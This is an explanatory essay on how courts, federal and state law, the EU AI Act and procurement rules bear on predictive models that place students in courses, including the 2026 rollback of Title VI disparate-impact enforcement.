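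In 1965, psychologists re-examined 1,272 students who were in the lowest track or about to enter it and found that about 820 did not belong there. Wright also cited a study of 69 young prisoners, most of them dropouts from the city's schools. Their average IQ was 78 on the verbal test the schools used and 98 on a nonverbal one. After a year of classes in prison, they gained 1.3 years in reading and 1.8 in arithmetic. That study had no comparison group, and prisoners who enroll in a diploma course are probably more motivated than most. The 1965 review is better evidence, though it can't show how many students the schools had placed too high.

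Wright thought the city should have checked whether the scores predicted its own students' achievement, but he warned in a footnote that such a check could mislead. If a school taught a student little because of a low score, the student would do badly and the test would seem accurate. A placement model that counts students kept out of algebra as failures has the same flaw.

Wright also found that elementary schools that were at least 85 percent Black spent a median of $292 per student a year, compared with $392 at those that were at least 85 percent white. The typical Black school was 15 percent over capacity, while the typical white school was 23 percent under. He ruled that these inequalities were unconstitutional even if nobody had planned them. He ordered the city to integrate its teaching staff, which he expected to narrow the spending gap because the better-paid teachers worked mainly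 at white schools. In 1971 he also ordered the city to keep each elementary school's per-student spending on teachers' pay and benefits within 5 percent of the average.

A prediction model would be harder to challenge than Hansen's tests. The city claimed its tests measured what a child could learn, and Wright could show they didn't. A district using a model can limit its claim to predicting who will pass, and by that standard the model that rejects everyone at School B is accurate. Wright's argument about unequal schools would still apply, but the Supreme Court later removed most of its constitutional basis. In 1973, the Court ruled that states may leave their school districts with unequal funding. In 1976, it ruled that a policy with unequal racial effects violates the Constitution only if officials intended to discriminate.

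According to McNamara (2023), the case mainly helped to start a more heated period of legal disputes over ability tests.

### Grouping that rests on past segregation

Tate County, Mississippi, relied on teachers' predictions instead of aptitude tests. Each year, a teacher judged a student's past performance and recommended a class for the next year, and the principal decided. Every elementary grade ended up with one to four all-Black classes.

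The case reached the federal appeals court for Mississippi and several nearby states. In the Fifth Circuit's *McNeal v. Tate County School District* (1975), the judges called the method "faculty-predicted ability grouping". They did not forbid it outright. But if grouping segregates students in a district that used to run separate schools, the district must show one of two things:

- Its method is not based on the present results of past segregation.
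- The grouping will remedy those results through better educational opportunities.

Black children had come from worse schools and would predictably achieve less at first, so grouping students by achievement would separate them again. The judges wanted the district to avoid such grouping until it was confident that students' low achievement was no longer due to their old schools.

In a district like this, a model trained on past grades would have trouble meeting the first condition, because its inputs and its label would both come from the years of unequal schooling. Removing race from the inputs would not help, since Tate County's method didn't formally use race either.

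To meet the second condition, the district would need evidence about the lower-level class, which no prediction can supply. The Bay Area's remedial pre-algebra would probably fail this condition, since its students learned less than similar students whom the district put in algebra.

*McNeal* now protects few students. In 1985, a neighboring appeals court let several Georgia districts keep ability grouping, partly because their current students had never attended the old segregated schools. The Justice Department is also trying to end more than 50 of the remaining court-supervised desegregation agreements, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it's moving to end more than 50 decades-old school desegregation cases*. The rule covers only the results of segregation, so it would not help School B's students if their school lacked a teacher for another reason.

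*Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a Florida case, comes closer to School B's problem. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the state could not deny students a diploma for failing a test unless it showed that schools had taught the material. By the same reasoning, a district should not hold missing instruction against a student. However, the ruling depended on students' legal claim to a diploma if they met the other requirements, and a seventh grader has a much weaker claim to a place in accelerated math.

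### The case against automated public decisions

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks raised similar objections to automated decisions in other public services in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which examined three American systems. Indiana automated much of its welfare processing and denied more than a million applications in three years. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for housing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scored families reported to the child-abuse hotline. The model drew on records of public services, so it had less data on families who paid for private therapy or drug treatment.

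None of Eubanks's three cases concerns education, and this last point applies only partly to schools. Public schools record grades and attendance for both rich and poor students, but fields such as foster care, food stamps and subsidized lunch describe only families who have dealt with public agencies.

In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research organization in New York, proposed a remedy called an algorithmic impact assessment. Before buying a system, an agency would tell the public what it planned to use and publish its own assessment of the likely harms. It would also take comments, give outside researchers access, and offer people a way to challenge decisions. The proposal covered public agencies in general, which would include school systems.

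New York City took a weaker approach with a 2018 law that created a task force to recommend rules for the city's automated decisions. These already included an algorithm for matching students with high schools, which combines families' choices with schools' priorities and doesn't predict how students will do. In 2019, two members, Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, told the city council that officials had not given the task force information about the systems in use. The task force couldn't assess those systems without that information. Its report that November offered general principles, and AI Now published a critical "shadow report" the next month.

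In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case against systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and base decisions on the predictions. They identified seven recurring flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may not measure what matters, and the people scored may differ from those in the training data. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, technical fixes don't remove disparities between groups, people can't easily contest their scores, and they may change their behavior to get a better score.

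One of their main examples, EAB's Navigate, predicts which college students will drop out. Several of the other flaws also appear in the evidence on schools, including the mismatch between risk and benefit and the poor calibration in Wisconsin. Strategic behavior seems a smaller problem in course placement than in school funding, because a student who studies harder to raise her score also learns something.

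Defenders of prediction usually reply that people are biased too, and that their bias is harder to check. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can change one input and rerun the model, but can't rerun a teacher's judgment with the student's race changed. The results in Wake County and at the seven New York colleges support this argument, because prediction reduced disparities that discretion or a test had produced.

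But this advantage exists only if outsiders can examine the system, and they cannot examine Nevada's undisclosed model. Human judgment can also correct an algorithm. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that using the Allegheny model's scores alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated. Call screeners, who could overrule the scores, reduced the gap to 9 points.

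Schools can also place students without relying on a secret model or a teacher's opinion. They can enroll students automatically based on a published test score, and they can hold a lottery near the cut-off to avoid treating tiny score differences as meaningful. A model should have to do better than these methods too.

### Federal civil rights law after 2025

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most colleges. For decades, federal regulations also barred *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others without good reason.

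*Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains how this enforcement worked. If the Education Department's civil rights office found that a policy disproportionately affected students of one race, the school had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Only the government could enforce the disparate-impact regulations, because the Supreme Court had barred private lawsuits under them in 2001.

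That process suited placement models well. If most of School B's students were Black, the civil rights office could have asked why the district needed a cut-off that admitted none of them. It could also have asked whether a qualified teacher, automatic enrollment or local norms would serve the same purpose with less harm.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (U.S. Department of Education, 2026) followed and took effect on July 24. The department's civil rights office now pursues only intentional discrimination, and these regulations no longer require colleges and schools to take steps to overcome the effects of past discrimination.

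The U.S. Department of Education argued that the old rule let demographic data alone prove a violation, and so pushed schools toward racial balancing. That argument omits the rule's second stage, in which a school could justify its policy. The concern about racial balancing is more reasonable, since a district that wants to avoid an investigation may adjust its numbers instead of improving its teaching. Education Week reported that the department also cited the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions.

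Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the Department of Education's final rule, according to the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Nixon Peabody expected lawsuits because the department had skipped the usual public comment period.

In the same week, the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (2026) also withdrew civil rights guidelines for vocational programs. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven more guidance documents in November, including some on English learners and racial harassment.

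The new rule treats similar models very differently:

| Practice | Federal position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model uses race as an input | Open to challenge as intentional discrimination |
| A model uses school or neighborhood and admits few Black students | No Title VI case without evidence of intent |
| Officials choose a neutral input in order to exclude Black students | Still illegal |

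Wisconsin's use of race is an example of the first row. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told García Mathewson that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts sounds compelling, but using race is hard to defend when the resulting label may not have helped anyone. The same standard could block a useful correction, such as adding race to Virginia's course model. A college that added race would take on more legal risk than one that kept the less fair model.

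Nixon Peabody notes that consistent use of neutral criteria can be a school's best evidence that it did not intend to discriminate. A district that applies the same cut-off to every student therefore has a good legal defense, even if the scores mostly reflect which schools had teachers. Schools must still keep civil rights data and give it to the department on request, so officials will still see the disparities, but they can no longer act on disparities alone.

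Districts that try to reduce disparities may also face questions about their motives. Parents at Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, challenged a plan that used a form of local norms, reserving places for the top 1.5 percent of each middle school's eighth graders. The plan reduced Asian American students' share of offers from about 73 to 54 percent, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In July 2025, however, the attorney general advised recipients of federal money to examine the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. The law firm Pillsbury's *US DOJ rescinds disparate impact rule* notes that this advice is in tension with rescinding the disparate impact rule.

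### State laws

States can still go further than the federal government. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among states whose civil rights laws may cover unequal effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars public bodies from using criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, and it lets people sue. A family at School B might therefore have a claim in Illinois that it would lack under Title VI.

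State AI laws are newer and vary more:

- *Colorado* passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about educational enrollment and opportunity. It would have required impact assessments. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and relies more on notices, explanations and human review.
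- *California* has privacy rules on automated decisions about admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion, with compliance due in January 2027. They apply to businesses, so a private career college may be covered but a public school district is not.
- *Oklahoma* does not let an AI tool be the primary basis for a grade or for promoting or holding back a student, according to Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*.

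Knox, a former Education Department official, notes that only a few states have passed laws requiring school systems to manage AI tools, and that most of those laws only require agencies to write policies. Even Oklahoma's rule, as she describes it, doesn't mention course placement. It might also have little effect if a teacher approves every recommendation without close review.

### The European Union's high-risk rules

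The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if schools or colleges use them to decide admission, assign students to institutions, evaluate learning, or assess what level of education a student should receive. Software that monitors exams for cheating is also high-risk. A model that sorts ten-year-olds into types of secondary school would clearly qualify, but a dropout warning that leads only to an offer of tutoring might not.

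In 2026, the EU postponed the start of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2 of that year to December 2, 2027. Developers will then have to document their systems, examine the training data for bias and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. Public schools and universities will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it. Students will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

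The Act requires training data that represent the people on whom a system will be used. The data in the two-school example meet this requirement, but the district still rejects School B. An assessment will miss this problem if no one asks about the teaching behind the students' results.

The Act also doesn't cover rules written entirely by people, such as an ordinary test cut-off. For such rules, and until the new duties begin, Europeans can use the EU's data protection law, which generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A school that almost always follows a model's score could face the same argument.

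### What a public assessment should disclose

Canada already requires federal agencies to complete and publish an impact assessment before they automate a decision. Each agency answers a questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards it needs. Canadian schools are outside this rule, but a school district could publish something similar. For course placement, six items would give parents and researchers most of what they need:

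| Item | What the district would publish |
|---|---|
| Label | The exact outcome, the years it comes from, and which students have no result |
| Inputs | Every fact the model uses, and how the district fills in missing values |
| Cut-off | The number, who chose it, and how many students a higher or lower one would admit |
| Old method | Who would gain or lose a place compared with the previous rule |
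| Results by school | Placements, pass rates and qualified teachers at each school |
| Appeal | Who can appeal, by what date, and with what evidence |

A district that publishes only a comparison of the model with past teacher recommendations could credit the model with an improvement that it could also get by hiring a teacher. Suppose teachers used to recommend 70 students from School A and 30 from School B for 100 places in algebra, and were no better than chance at picking students within each school. With an 80 percent pass rate at A and 50 percent at B, 71 of the 100 would pass. The model fills all 100 places from A, and 80 pass, so it seems better. But if a qualified teacher raised School B's pass rate to 80 percent, 80 would pass under either method.

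The results by school should include staffing. For very small schools, a district would have to combine several years' results so that readers couldn't identify individual students.

An appeal is useful only if it can change the placement before the course starts. Students and parents should be able to file appeals themselves rather than depend on the school to do it, as they had to in England in 2020. In a simple case, a boy kept out by a missing fifth-grade score could send in the score from his old school. A student at School B has no such mistake to correct and would need another option, such as a placement test or a trial period in the class.

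Under FERPA, the federal student privacy law, American parents can inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. A risk score that a school keeps in a student's file probably counts as a record under this law. But the law doesn't let parents challenge the score's cut-off or demand the formula from a vendor.

### Conditions on buying a model

Districts have the most power over a vendor before they sign a contract. J.B. Branch's *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that states set common rules for buying AI and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. It also recommends monitoring systems after purchase, strictly limiting predictive policing in schools, training superintendents, and creating state programs to help districts and hold vendors accountable.

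State help matters because many districts can't evaluate a vendor's claims or negotiate a good contract. The districts that most need to know whether a model misjudges their students are likely to have the fewest staff who could check. A state could evaluate a widely used product once and share the findings, though each district would still need its own results, broken down by school.

Branch's June 2026 proposal relied partly on the risk that biased historical data would create liability under Title VI. The July rule removed much of that risk at the federal level. A district can still require by contract what the regulation no longer requires, but it now has less legal reason to do so.

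Knox proposes a stricter condition, that an AI tool must pass a bias test before it is eligible for a school contract. An evaluator would give the tool nearly identical student work, changing only the name and other signs of the student's background, and compare the responses. Districts could add this to the privacy checks most already run. It is a good test for software that grades essays or gives advice, such as the language models that favored "affluent" students. But it would miss the problem at School B. Changing a student's name has no effect on a placement model that never sees it, and the records of two students at unequal schools are not nearly identical.

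An evaluator could test for that problem by changing the school instead and keeping the student's own scores the same. In the two-school example, this would raise a student's predicted chance from 50 to 80 percent. The vendor might have a good explanation, but the district would then know it was rejecting students because of where they had been taught.

Procurement rules also don't cover systems that public agencies build themselves. Wisconsin's education department built its own dropout model, and Ofqual designed its own grading formula. A spreadsheet made by a district employee can keep as many students out of algebra as a commercial product can. States could close this gap by requiring an assessment whenever a district adopts a rule for placing students, whether the rule is a company's product, a government office's formula or a cutoff on a single test.
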